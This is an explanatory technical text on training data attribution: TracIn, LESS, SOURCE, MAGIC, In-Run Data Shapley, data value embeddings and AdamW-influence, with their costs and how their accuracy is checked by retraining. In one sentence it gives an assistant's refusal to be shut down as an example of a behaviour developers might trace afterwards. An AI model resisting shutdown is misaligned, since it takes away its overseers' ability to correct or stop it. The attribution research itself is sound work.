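*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which tracks the query's loss through training. If each training step uses a single example, TracIn's ideal score for example z is the net reduction in the query's loss over all the steps that use z. The scores for the whole training set add up to the total fall in that loss over training.

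A step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each step. To a first approximation, this lowers the query's loss by η times the dot product of the two gradients. The score is therefore

**TracIn score of z for q = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)**

where the sum covers every step t that used z, and θₜ stands for the parameters at that step. If each step averages over a batch of b examples, each term is divided by b.

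For example, suppose that training uses z twice with a learning rate of 0.1. The first time, the query gradient is (1, 1) and the gradient of z is (2, 0), so the dot product is 2 and the query's loss falls by about 0.2. The second time, later in training, the gradients have shrunk to (0.5, 1) and (0.4, 0.1), so the dot product is 0.3 and the loss falls by about 0.03. The score for z is the sum, 0.23.

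The approximation is accurate when steps are small. For a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps.

TracIn also measures something different from an influence function. It measures how much the steps on z lowered the query's loss, while an influence function estimates how that loss would change if z were missing. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contains near-copies, because removing one copy may change nothing even if the copies together matter a great deal. The disadvantage is that TracIn doesn't account for later training, which may undo a step's effect or make it redundant.

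### From every step to a few checkpoints

The full sum needs the parameters at every step, so someone must either save them all or repeat the training run. The practical version, TracInCP, uses k saved checkpoints instead:

**TracInCP score = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(q, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ), for checkpoints i = 1 to k**

The derivation assumes that training uses each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant over that interval. This fits a run of several epochs that saves a checkpoint after each epoch. In a single-epoch pretraining run, each example appears only once, but the formula scores it at all k checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues also give an interpretation that suits this case, in which the score estimates what the example would have contributed if training had used it at each checkpoint.

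TracInCP needs one gradient pass per checkpoint. Li and colleagues measured 68 hours for one pass with OLMo-3-7B, so five checkpoints would take about 340 hours, or two weeks. The LoGRA store would grow from 1.6 to 8 TiB if it kept each checkpoint's gradients separately. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens, five passes would take about 4.5 million A100-hours and cost roughly $17.5 million.

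Using checkpoints can require more training gradients than computing the full sum. In a single-epoch run, the full sum needs one gradient per training example, while five checkpoints need five. However, checkpoints avoid two requirements of repeating the run. Repeating it requires the exact order of the data, and the query's gradient has to be computed at every step, so the queries must be known before the run starts.

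As with a single checkpoint, many queries can share the passes, and projected gradients can be saved for later queries. Pruthi and colleagues suggest joining an example's projected gradients from all the checkpoints into one vector, so a single nearest-neighbour search can find the highest-scoring examples.

### A gradient store for choosing fine-tuning data

In *LESS* (2024), Xia, Malladi and colleagues built a store of this kind to choose fine-tuning data. Given a few examples of a task, such as answering questions about a passage, LESS searches about 270,000 instruction examples for the 5% most likely to improve the model's performance on that task.

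The method first fine-tunes small adapters on a random 5% of the data for four epochs and saves a checkpoint after each epoch. It then computes the adapter gradient of every candidate example at each checkpoint and projects each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

Before projection, LESS converts each training gradient into the step that Adam would take. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If one parameter's gradients are usually around 2 and another's around 0.1, an example with gradient (2, 0.1) would move both parameters by about the same distance, even though the first component of the plain gradient is 20 times the second. LESS adjusts only the training gradients, since the model isn't trained on the query.

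LESS sums the cosine similarities between query and training gradients over epochs, weighting each epoch by its learning rate. Xia and colleagues chose cosine similarity because they average the loss over an example's tokens, which gives short examples larger gradients. Plain dot products ranked short examples too high and led to much worse results.

Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100, and storing them takes 17.7 GB. Choosing data for a new task then takes less than a minute. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the chosen examples and averaged its scores on three benchmarks.

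| How the 5% was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
| Gradients from the pretrained model, without fine-tuning first | 46.2 |
| LESS with one checkpoint | 47.8 |
| LESS with four checkpoints | 49.3 |
| LESS with four checkpoints, after fine-tuning first on all the data | 50.5 |

Using one checkpoint gave a little over half the improvement of using four, with about a quarter of the gradient computation. The choice of checkpoint mattered too, since selecting data with gradients from the pretrained model was hardly better than selecting it at random. That version also lacked the Adam adjustment, because the running averages from pretraining were not available, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checkpoint.

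LESS takes its checkpoints from a short separate run, not from the training that produced the model. Its scores can therefore be used to predict which examples would help in future fine-tuning, but not to explain why an existing model behaves as it does.

### What later training does to an effect

Unrolling follows an example's effect through the rest of training. If a step shifts the parameters slightly, the next step changes that shift because the gradients at the new position are different. With plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies the shift by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch.

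In the earlier two-parameter example, with curvatures of 4 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies a shift in the first parameter by 0.6 and a shift in the second by 0.9. After ten steps, 0.6% of the first shift and 35% of the second remain.

Suppose that the query gradient is (1, 1) and that training used two examples, a and b, once each, ten steps before the end. Their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 1). TracIn scores a at 0.2 and b at 0.1, so it ranks a first. Unrolling scores them at about 0.001 and 0.035, so it ranks b first.

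This calculation also shows where the inverse Hessian comes from. If training uses an example at every step for a very long time, the remaining effects add up to η(1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 1/4 for the first parameter. For the second, the same sum with 0.9 in place of 0.6 gives 1. These are the entries of the inverse Hessian, and the scores become 0.5 for a and 1 for b, as in the influence function.

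Exact unrolling needs the parameters at every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model anyone had used it on by then had 300,000 parameters.

### SOURCE: treating training as a few segments

Bae, Lin and colleagues' own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each one. It can then replace the step-by-step product with a formula. For a segment of K steps and a direction with curvature σ, the effect of training on an example is its gradient multiplied by

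**(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ**

Each later segment multiplies the effect by e^(−ηKσ), using that segment's values of η, K and σ. The table shows both factors for a segment of ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature | Factor in an influence function, 1/σ | Factor in SOURCE | Share left after another such segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 99% |

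The two methods nearly agree in the steepest direction. They differ in the flattest direction because an undamped influence function is calculated as if training had reached the minimum, while ten steps can move the parameters only a short distance. An influence function with a damping term of 1/(ηK) behaves much like SOURCE with one segment, so the formula also gives a reason to choose that amount of damping.

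Segments are useful when training has several stages. If a and b appeared only in the first of two such segments, their scores would be 0.49 and 0.63 at the end of that segment, but 0.009 and 0.23 at the end of training. An ordinary influence function can't distinguish the two points in training because it treats the data from both stages as one dataset.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments for most of their tests of SOURCE. The method fits EK-FAC and computes the training gradients at every checkpoint, so six checkpoints take six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A variant averages the parameters within each segment first, which reduces the factor to three. If only the data from one segment matters, SOURCE needs the training gradients only at that segment's checkpoints.

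SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over a segment of training, so it doesn't need the exact step at which training used the example. It can also reuse its gradient passes across many queries if it stores one vector per segment for each query. In the researchers' tests on models up to GPT-2, SOURCE usually predicted the effects of retraining better than influence functions and TracIn.

### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

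SOURCE approximates the training run, whereas *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through it exactly. MAGIC gives every training example a weight of 1 and computes how the final model's loss on the query would change if that weight changed slightly. The starting parameters and data order stay fixed, so the result describes one specific model rather than an average over possible training runs.

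The calculation goes through training in reverse:

1. Compute the query gradient at the final parameters.
2. Load the parameters and the batch from the last step, and compute how each example's weight in that batch affected the query's loss.
3. Carry the query's derivative back through that step, and repeat for the step before it.

In the two-parameter example, the derivative starts as (1, 1) and becomes (0.6, 0.9) after one step back and (0.006, 0.35) after ten. Multiplying by the learning rate and the gradients of a and b gives the same 0.001 and 0.035 as before. One backward run scores every training example. It can also differentiate through Adam's running averages, so it doesn't need to approximate the Hessian or assume plain gradient descent.

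Storing the state of every step would take too much space. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the parameters and Adam's two averages take up 96 GB at four bytes per number, so 10,000 steps would fill almost a petabyte. MAGIC therefore saves only some states and recomputes the rest by replaying parts of the run.

The Bergson library offers two replay schemes. For a run of N steps, the original scheme keeps about log N states on disk and takes computation proportional to N log N. Quirke and colleagues added a second scheme, which keeps about √N states on disk but takes computation proportional only to N. One simple way to do this for a 10,000-step run is to save every 100th state, then work backwards through the 100 stretches, replaying each one once and holding its states in memory while differentiating through them.

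| Steps in the run | Original scheme: states on disk, replayed steps | Second scheme: states on disk, replayed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10, 10,000 | 32, 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20, 20 million | 1,000, 1 million |

These figures use base-2 logarithms and leave out constant factors, so they show how resource use grows, not how long a run takes. They also leave out the backward calculation itself. Ilyas and Engstrom report that, in practice, one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

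### What does each new query cost?

Every new query needs another backward run, because the derivative starts from that query's gradient. Saved states can be reused, but the replay and the backward calculation must be repeated. Ilyas and Engstrom leave sharing this work between queries to future research.

The table extrapolates from the 68-hour pass for OLMo-3-7B. It assumes that one epoch of training takes as long as one gradient pass, and leaves out Hessian fitting and dot products.

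| Method | Hours for 1 query | Hours for 80 queries |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 68 | 68 |
| TracIn, 5 checkpoints | 340 | 340 |
| SOURCE, 6 checkpoints | 408 | 408 |
| SOURCE, parameters averaged in 3 segments | 204 | 204 |
| MAGIC, 1 epoch | 204–340 | 16,000–27,000 |

For a single query, MAGIC's running time is competitive with that of the other multi-checkpoint methods. In a test on a small image classifier, it took 15 minutes on an A100, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs stays nearly constant.

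MAGIC therefore suits questions that can be combined into one query. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly hazardous biology text, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that had most improved its score on a biosecurity test. They combined the test questions into one query, so they needed only one backward run through about 1,000 steps. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

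MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the data from those steps then gets no score.

### Choosing checkpoints

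Pruthi and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, and saving more of them where it falls faster. They advise against saving them at the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates, or after convergence, when the gradients are too small to add much. In the earlier example, a checkpoint near the second use of z would give a score of 0.03 and miss the 0.2 from the first use.

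Their digit classifier showed the same pattern. Scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the sum over every step than scores from the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially if they came from periods when the loss was falling quickly.

Too few checkpoints can also miss whole categories of data. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in a set of small photographs, then looked for the wrong labels by scoring each example's influence on itself. The checkpoint from epoch 30 found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 put more weight on trucks, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. Weighting all the checkpoints equally worked about as well as weighting them by learning rate, so the choice of checkpoints may matter more than their weights.

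For SOURCE, the checkpoints have to represent the average gradient and curvature of their segment. If the gradient or curvature changes quickly, using more segments improves the approximation but requires more passes.

### Errors that build up along the way

Scores can be inaccurate even when a method follows every training step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an efficient form of unrolling called SGD-influence. They removed one example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change.

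The largest correctable error arose because SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, while the models were trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The researchers derived AdamW-influence, which follows the effect through AdamW's running averages as well as the parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
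|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Simple digit classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation, which treats the effect of removing an example as linear. Each step adds a small error, which is larger at higher learning rates, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. On the digit classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly if the batch came near the end of training, but much less well if it came early. Even with the right algorithm, scores for early data can be unreliable, especially at high learning rates.

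Deng and colleagues also found that predicting the effect of training examples fewer steps ahead can work better. When they chose examples by their predicted effect a fixed number of steps later, the best number of steps rose from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. They also derived an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining. On the digit classifiers, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

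These experiments don't test TracIn with a few checkpoints, or MAGIC. This version of TracIn leaves out the effects of later steps altogether and adds error by skipping most of the run. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's predictions were nearly perfect when they removed a random 1% of the data from smooth training runs.

### When the checkpoints are missing

The developers of most open-weight models release only the final parameters. Quirke and colleagues give Llama and Qwen as examples, and note that outside users can apply MAGIC and SOURCE only to their own fine-tuning runs of such models. A few projects, such as Pythia, also publish intermediate checkpoints and the order of the training data.

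The methods differ in what else they need. TracIn needs the checkpoints, the training data and preferably the learning rates. SOURCE also needs the number of steps in each segment, but not the order of the data within a segment. LESS and AdamW-influence need Adam's running averages, which triple the size of a checkpoint. MAGIC needs enough information to repeat the run exactly, including the starting state, the settings and the contents of every batch.

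Someone who fine-tunes a model can save all of this from the start. But the resulting scores cover only the fine-tuning data, so they can't be used to trace a behaviour the model learned in pretraining.

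## Can gradients be collected while the model trains?

A separate gradient pass repeats work that training has already done. Training computes the factors of every example's gradient, combines them into the batch's total, and then discards them. A developer who plans ahead can avoid the separate pass by using or saving the factors before training discards them.

For an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens, a separate pass to collect the gradients would take nearly 900,000 A100-hours, about as many as the training epoch itself. Collecting them during training would add only about 45,000 A100-hours if it slowed training by 5%.

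### Scoring each batch during training

In-Run Data Shapley, a method by Wang and colleagues, scores the examples in each batch as training uses them. It builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount the player adds to all the smaller teams they could join. Earlier methods that applied this rule to training data treated the trained model's performance as the winnings, so they had to retrain the model on many subsets of the data.

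Wang and colleagues apply the Shapley value to one training step at a time. The players are the examples in the batch, and the winnings are the fall in the query's loss. To a first approximation, as in TracIn, each example lowers that loss by the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient and the query's, regardless of the other examples in the batch. Averaging this contribution over subsets of the batch leaves it unchanged, so it is the example's Shapley value for the step. Summing these values over all steps gives TracIn's ideal score.

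Each training step works as follows:

1. Add the query to the batch and run the model forwards.
2. Run one backward pass on the sum of all the losses. Each example's output gradients depend only on its own loss, so they stay separate.
3. At each layer, use these factors to compute the dot product of the query's gradient with every training example's gradient.
4. Add up the dot products over the layers, multiply by the learning rate and add the result to each example's running total.
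5. Compute the batch gradient from the training examples alone, so that the model does not train on the query, and update the parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large public text collection, with the copyrighted parts removed. A full run took about four days on one A100. Training with scoring was almost as fast as ordinary training, and more than 30 times faster than a version that computed each gradient separately.

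The overhead grows with the number of queries, because each query's gradient changes whenever the parameters change and the software has to run every query again at every step. One query adds about 6% to a batch of 16 sequences, but 80 queries would make the batch six times as large, before counting the dot products. Larger batches reduce the relative overhead, but GPUs often process a large batch in several parts, and the software must then either run the queries again for each part or keep their factors in memory.

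Wang and colleagues also used the scores to clean a 10-billion-token sample of the Pile. They removed the texts with negative scores and retrained the model, which then needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Computing the scores had already required a full training run, so the cleaning saves compute only if the developer trains more models on the cleaned data.

### What the second-order version adds

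The first-order score leaves out the curvature of the query's loss, so two copies of an example in the same batch each get full credit, even if the second adds less than the first. The second-order score subtracts a term for this overlap.

Suppose an example has gradient (2, 0), the query gradient is (1, 1), the learning rate is 0.1 and the query's loss has a curvature of 2 in every direction. The first-order score is 0.2 for each copy of the example in the batch. The second-order score is 0.16 if the batch has one copy. If it has two, each copy scores 0.12, and the total of 0.24 matches the actual fall in the query's loss. The correction covers only examples in the same batch, so it misses copies that appear at different training steps.

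On GPT-2, the first-order approximation usually predicted the change in loss at a step with a relative error below 10%, and the second-order one with an error below 4%. The second-order version needs another backward pass, which makes training about twice as slow.

The extra accuracy of second-order scores made little difference in a search for original training texts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new texts on the same topic as a training text, then ranked about 320,000 training texts by their scores for each new text. The original ranked 146th on average with first-order scores and 142nd with second-order scores, compared with 292nd with influence functions and below 20,000th with keyword search.

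### Adjusting the scores for Adam

Both versions assume plain gradient descent, in which a batch moves the parameters by the sum of its examples' separate steps. Adam rescales each parameter's step, which can change the ranking of examples. Suppose two parameters have typical gradient sizes of 2 and 0.1, as in the LESS example, and the query gradient is (1, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the query, and one with gradient (0, 0.1) has a dot product of 0.1. Dividing the training gradients by the typical sizes changes the dot products to 0.5 and 1, so the second example now ranks higher.

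The current batch also affects the typical sizes, so the effects of its examples no longer add up exactly. The linear approximation by Ding and colleagues avoids this by treating Adam's running averages from before the step as fixed. The software can then compute the scores in one backward pass.

On GPT-2 small, with batches of 16 sequences, training with this version ran at 95% of ordinary speed. Peak memory was almost the same as in ordinary training, at about 5.2 GB, whereas computing every gradient separately took 13 GB.

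To check the scores, Ding and colleagues compared them with the actual effect of single Adam steps. The correlation was above 0.99 for their exact Adam formula. For the plain formula, they report 0.84 in one place and 0.74 in another. The faster, factor-based scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores from the exact formula.

Evidence conflicts on how much adjusting for Adam matters in practice. In Ding and colleagues' search for rewritten texts, with about 1,000 candidates, the plain formula ranked the source 166th on average even when the query repeated part of it word for word, while the Adam version ranked it between 3rd and 4th. In the equivalent test, Wang and colleagues' plain formula ranked the source first among 320,000 texts, and they consider it an effective proxy for Adam.

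*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) concludes that the Adam adjustment makes scores more accurate, but that scores computed without it keep most of their usefulness for later tasks. It also shows that weight decay, the slight shrinking of parameters that distinguishes AdamW from Adam, doesn't affect the ranking of examples at a given step, because it adds the same amount to every example's score.

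### Accounting for later training

In-Run Data Shapley measures an example's effect at the training step that uses it, but not how much of that effect remains at the end of training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced data value embeddings to estimate the remaining effect.

A data value embedding estimates how one use of a training example shifts the final parameters. It starts as the learning rate η times the example's gradient, and every later step multiplies it by I − ηH, as in unrolling. For a new query, the program computes the query's gradient at the final parameters and takes its dot product with each embedding.

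In the earlier unrolling example, the model trained on a and b ten steps before the end of training. Their embeddings are about (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.035). For the query gradient (1, 1), the scores are 0.001 and 0.035, the same as before. For a later query with gradient (1, −1), the same embeddings give 0.001 and −0.035, with no new pass over the training data.

The method approximates each step's Hessian from the gradients in that batch. An example's embedding then depends only on its own gradient and on the gradients and embeddings of later examples:

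**embedding of z = η∇L(z) − η Σ (∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)) × embedding of z′**

where the sum covers every example z′ from later steps. Suppose an early example has gradient (2, 0), the learning rate is 0.1 and only one example follows it. If the later example has gradient (1, 0), its embedding is (0.1, 0), and the early one's falls from (0.2, 0) to (0.18, 0). If the later gradient is (0, 1), the early embedding stays at (0.2, 0). An early text about quantum computing therefore loses influence if training later uses many similar texts.

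The software saves a projected gradient for every example during training. When training ends, it works backwards from the last step, updating a matrix that summarises the later examples so that it doesn't have to compare every pair of examples. It treats each layer separately to keep this matrix small.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile. The embeddings took up 171 GB, about the same as a LoGRA store, and would take about 17 TB for the whole Pile at the same vector length. The program computed 668 embeddings per second, while LoGRA processed 42 examples per second. But LoGRA's figure includes running the model on every example, whereas the embeddings were computed from gradients saved during training, so the 16-fold difference comes from reusing work rather than from computing gradients faster.

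The embeddings also showed that an example's influence depends on when the model trains on it. Data from a brief period at the start of the Pythia run had a large influence on the final model, data from the long middle period had little, and influence rose again towards the end. In another test, choosing batches carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout.

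Wang and colleagues checked the embeddings against retraining only for a small digit classifier trained with plain gradient descent. The predicted and actual effects had a high rank correlation in that test. For language models, they used the formula for plain gradient descent as a proxy for Adam.

### Following an effect through AdamW

AdamW-influence, the method by Deng and colleagues, extends this backward calculation to AdamW. AdamW's running average of past gradients spreads an example's effect over many steps. With a common setting, each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in that average, and its weight shrinks by 10% at every later step. About 10% of an example's direct effect therefore comes at the step that uses it, and about 65% comes within the first ten steps.

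The method removes the example's gradient from its batch, calculates how this changes the parameters and both running averages, and tracks all three changes through the remaining training steps. Tracking three vectors instead of one triples the size of the running matrix and the amount of computation, but each example's final vector stays the same length.

The software also has to save the running averages from every step, which adds little storage if batches are large. For a batch of 32, it saves 35 vectors per step instead of 33.

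Random projection doesn't work here because it mixes parameters together, and AdamW adjusts each one separately. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the gradient's entries. For language models, they repeat the calculation with ten subsets and average the scores.

In runs of only 16 training steps, Liu and colleagues found that the method needs such subsets even for fairly small language models. With full gradients, it ran on GPT-2 but exceeded the 183 GB of memory on a B200 GPU for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With ten subsets of 8,192 entries per layer, it ran on a 7-billion-parameter model and used 138 GB.

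### Capturing gradients from existing training code

Liu and colleagues' library, dattri-LLM, collects gradients during training without requiring developers to rewrite their training software. It uses hooks, small functions that run automatically whenever the model uses a layer. One hook records the layer's inputs during the forward pass, and another records its output gradients during the backward pass. Developers only have to put their existing training call inside a block of code that switches the hooks on. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with the Hugging Face, TRL and OLMo training libraries.

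The hooks can shorten the factors immediately, so the full ones do not accumulate in memory. When training runs across several GPUs, each GPU saves its own records and the library combines them later. The library identifies each example by a code computed from the example's contents, so its gradient is easy to find even if training shuffled the data.

Any adjustment for Adam needs the running averages from the training step that used the example. The library therefore makes the adjustment during capture, before the next update changes them. For methods such as AdamW-influence, it also saves the averages.

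Capturing gradients during training takes little time, but using them can take more. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in batches of eight. They compared each batch with one example of the target task and dropped the lower-scoring half. An ordinary step took 89 milliseconds, and a step with this selection took 146. A separate program written for the selection method took 154 milliseconds per step.

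### The limits of collecting during training

In-Run Data Shapley requires the query before training begins. This works for a fixed benchmark but not for a behaviour that developers discover afterwards, such as an assistant's refusal to be shut down. Wang and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints for later queries, but this again requires separate gradient passes.

Saving compressed gradients during training allows later queries, but the store grows each time training uses an example. Three epochs take three times as much space as one, because each use produces a different gradient. Saving the 52 petabytes estimated earlier for 15 trillion tokens would require writing an average of 6.7 GB per second over a 90-day run.

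When gradients are collected during training, each example's gradient is computed with the model's parameters at the step when that example is used. Two identical texts can therefore get different scores because training used them at different steps. In Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 run, general web pages helped the model predict a mathematical text during the first few steps, then briefly made its predictions worse, and later had almost no effect. These differences help explain what happened in a particular run, but they make it harder to judge which texts are generally useful, because the order of the data is partly random.

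Gradients saved during training cannot directly replace a gradient store for the finished model, because an influence function compares query and training gradients at the same parameters, and the saved gradients come from thousands of different versions of the model. Data value embeddings and AdamW-influence correct for this, but only approximately.

Collecting gradients during training doesn't help with a model that has already been trained, unless its developer saved them. Repeating the run to collect them would take at least as much compute as the original training, and the attribution scores would apply to the original model only if the new run reproduced its starting parameters and data order. Computing gradients in a separate pass after training requires only the finished model and its training data.

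## How is a cheap estimate checked, and how do the methods compare?

The direct way to check an influence estimate is to change the training data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. This can take hundreds of times as much computation as the gradient pass used to produce the estimate. Researchers therefore run most retraining tests on GPT-2 or smaller models, and often test larger models with a single training step per query.

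### Retraining on random halves of the data

Li and colleagues computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for GPT-2 small as follows:

1. Draw 100 random halves of the 233,000 training sequences.
2. Train five models from scratch on each half and average their losses on each query.
3. For each half, add up the attribution scores of its sequences. A higher sum predicts a lower loss on the query.
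4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results over the 100 halves, and average it over 487 queries.

For example, suppose four training examples have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1. The scores sum to 4 for the half with the first and second examples, 2 for the half with the first and fourth, and 1 for the half with the second and third. If retraining on these halves gives results in the same order, the correlation is 1. If the last two swap places, it is 0.5.

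The 500 training runs take as much computation as 250 runs on the full data. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained for one epoch on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 225 million A100-hours, or $900 million at $4 an hour. But the same retrained models can test any number of attribution methods, and each new query needs only a forward pass through each model. Bae and colleagues averaged LDS over up to 2,000 queries.

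Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, looked for ways to use fewer retrained models. Models trained on the same subset with different random seeds have different losses, and this noise lowers the measured correlation:

**measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)**

Here R is the number of models per subset, and λ is the variance caused by the seeds divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. The formula applies to ordinary correlation, but rank correlation falls in nearly the same way. For GPT-2 on a small Wikipedia dataset, λ was typically 0.39, so a perfect method would score about 0.85 with one model per subset and 0.96 with five. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, and a perfect method would score about 0.48 and 0.77.

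Two models per subset are enough to estimate λ, and the formula then gives the score that five models would produce. On GPT-2, this method was as accurate as training all five, with 2.3 to 3.3 times fewer runs. A similar reduction would cut 500 runs to between 150 and 220, which is still far too many for a large model.

Using few subsets also lowers the average rank correlation. If the true value is 0.394, the expected measurement is about 0.32 with four subsets and 0.39 with 100. Vary and colleagues corrected for this too. On the image classifier, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

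### Removing individual examples

LDS changes half of the data at once, so it gives little information about individual examples. Leave-one-out retraining tests individual examples directly, but the effect of one example is often smaller than the random difference between two training runs. Li and colleagues averaged their leave-one-out test over 50 seeds, so they needed 2,550 runs to test 50 examples from a set of only 1,024.

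Leave-one-out replay avoids this noise by repeating the same training run. Liu and colleagues trained each model for 16 steps on 512 sequences of 128 tokens. They replayed the run 50 times, each time leaving one randomly chosen sequence out of its batch and keeping everything else the same. For each of 64 held-out query sequences, they computed the rank correlation between the changes in loss and the attribution scores. They used 32-bit arithmetic and switched off all sources of randomness because the changes in loss were so small.

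The replays can test any number of methods and queries, but the results cover only one training run. They also give little information about the top of the ranking, the part users normally read, because a random sample of 50 of the 512 sequences contains, on average, only about one of the ten most influential for a query.

Removing the top-ranked examples tests that part of the ranking. Li and colleagues did this for ten queries, using the full GPT-2 training set, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Removing the top 128 sequences raised the query's perplexity by 0.87 for LoRIF's ranking and 0.90 for LoGRA's, a difference within the margin of error. Removing the top 25% raised it by 13.1 for LoRIF and 12.7 for LoGRA. Although LoRIF had a higher LDS (0.343, compared with 0.312), removing its top examples had about the same effect as removing LoGRA's.

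This test requires training new models for every query and method. Testing ten queries with two methods took 480 retraining runs, because each combination of query and method required runs for four removal sizes, both ends of the ranking and three seeds.

### One training step for large models

The tail-patch score measures how much one training step on the top-ranked examples raises the probability of the query's completion, so it needs no retraining. Li and colleagues computed it on OLMo-3-7B using the top eight examples for each of 1,000 queries. This required gradients for about 8,000 examples, or 0.4% of the number needed to build the gradient store.

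Li and colleagues computed both LDS and tail-patch scores on GPT-2 small for a range of methods and settings. The two scores were almost linearly related, with RepSim furthest from the line. The researchers concluded that tail-patch scores are a faithful substitute for LDS on models too large to retrain repeatedly.

The evidence for this comes from a model with 124 million parameters. There were no LDS results for OLMo-3-7B or Apertus-70B to compare with. The tail-patch settings also differed between the large models, with 48 examples per step for Apertus-70B.

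The measures also test different things. LDS uses the scores of all the examples in each subset, while the tail-patch score uses only the few highest-scoring ones. The tail-patch score also measures the effect of one extra training step at the end of training, which can differ from the effect of leaving an example out from the start.

Tail-patch scores may also be less sensitive to the quality of the Hessian, because a step of plain gradient descent raises the log-probability of the completion, to a first approximation, in proportion to the plain dot product of the gradients, with no inverse Hessian. On GPT-2 small, LoGRA's LDS was more than five times that of plain dot products. On OLMo-3-7B, its tail-patch score was only 1.3 times as high as theirs (0.55%, compared with 0.41%). The change of model or the change of measure could explain the smaller gap, and only retraining the larger model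 would show which does.

Berdoz and colleagues also checked tail-patch scores against retraining, but for only four queries and with at most 100 examples removed.

### Accuracy and running time in Bergson

Quirke and colleagues used their Bergson library to compare four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models. The last column gives each method's approximate computation, according to their documentation, as a multiple of one training run.

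| Method | LDS | Margin of error (95%) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.005 | 3–5 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.039 | not given |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.015 | 1 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.015 | 1 |

MAGIC's lead is partly due to the test. MAGIC differentiates through one particular training run, so it could hardly reach 0.983 if the retrained models also differed in their random seeds. The retraining runs therefore probably kept the data in the same order, which Bergson can do by giving removed examples a weight of zero. Influence functions don't use the order of the data, so they can't predict effects that depend on it.

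The result also depends on smooth training. *MAGIC Attribution*, a guide from EleutherAI, which developed Bergson, recommends preventing sudden jumps in the loss through measures such as larger batches and limits on gradient size. The result is also sensitive to a constant in Adam, whose value Quirke and colleagues had to choose.

One experiment compared the running times of MAGIC, EK-FAC, TrackStar and gradient cosine similarity for a 160-million-parameter model on one A100, increasing the number of training tokens a thousandfold. The reference was the time needed to train the model on the same tokens. If each method takes a fixed number of training runs, ten times as much text takes about ten times as long.

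Under one of MAGIC's replay schemes, computation may grow faster than the number of training steps, N. The MAGIC paper gives it as proportional to N, while EleutherAI's guide gives N√N. At the second rate, a run with 100 times as many steps would need 1,000 times as much replay.

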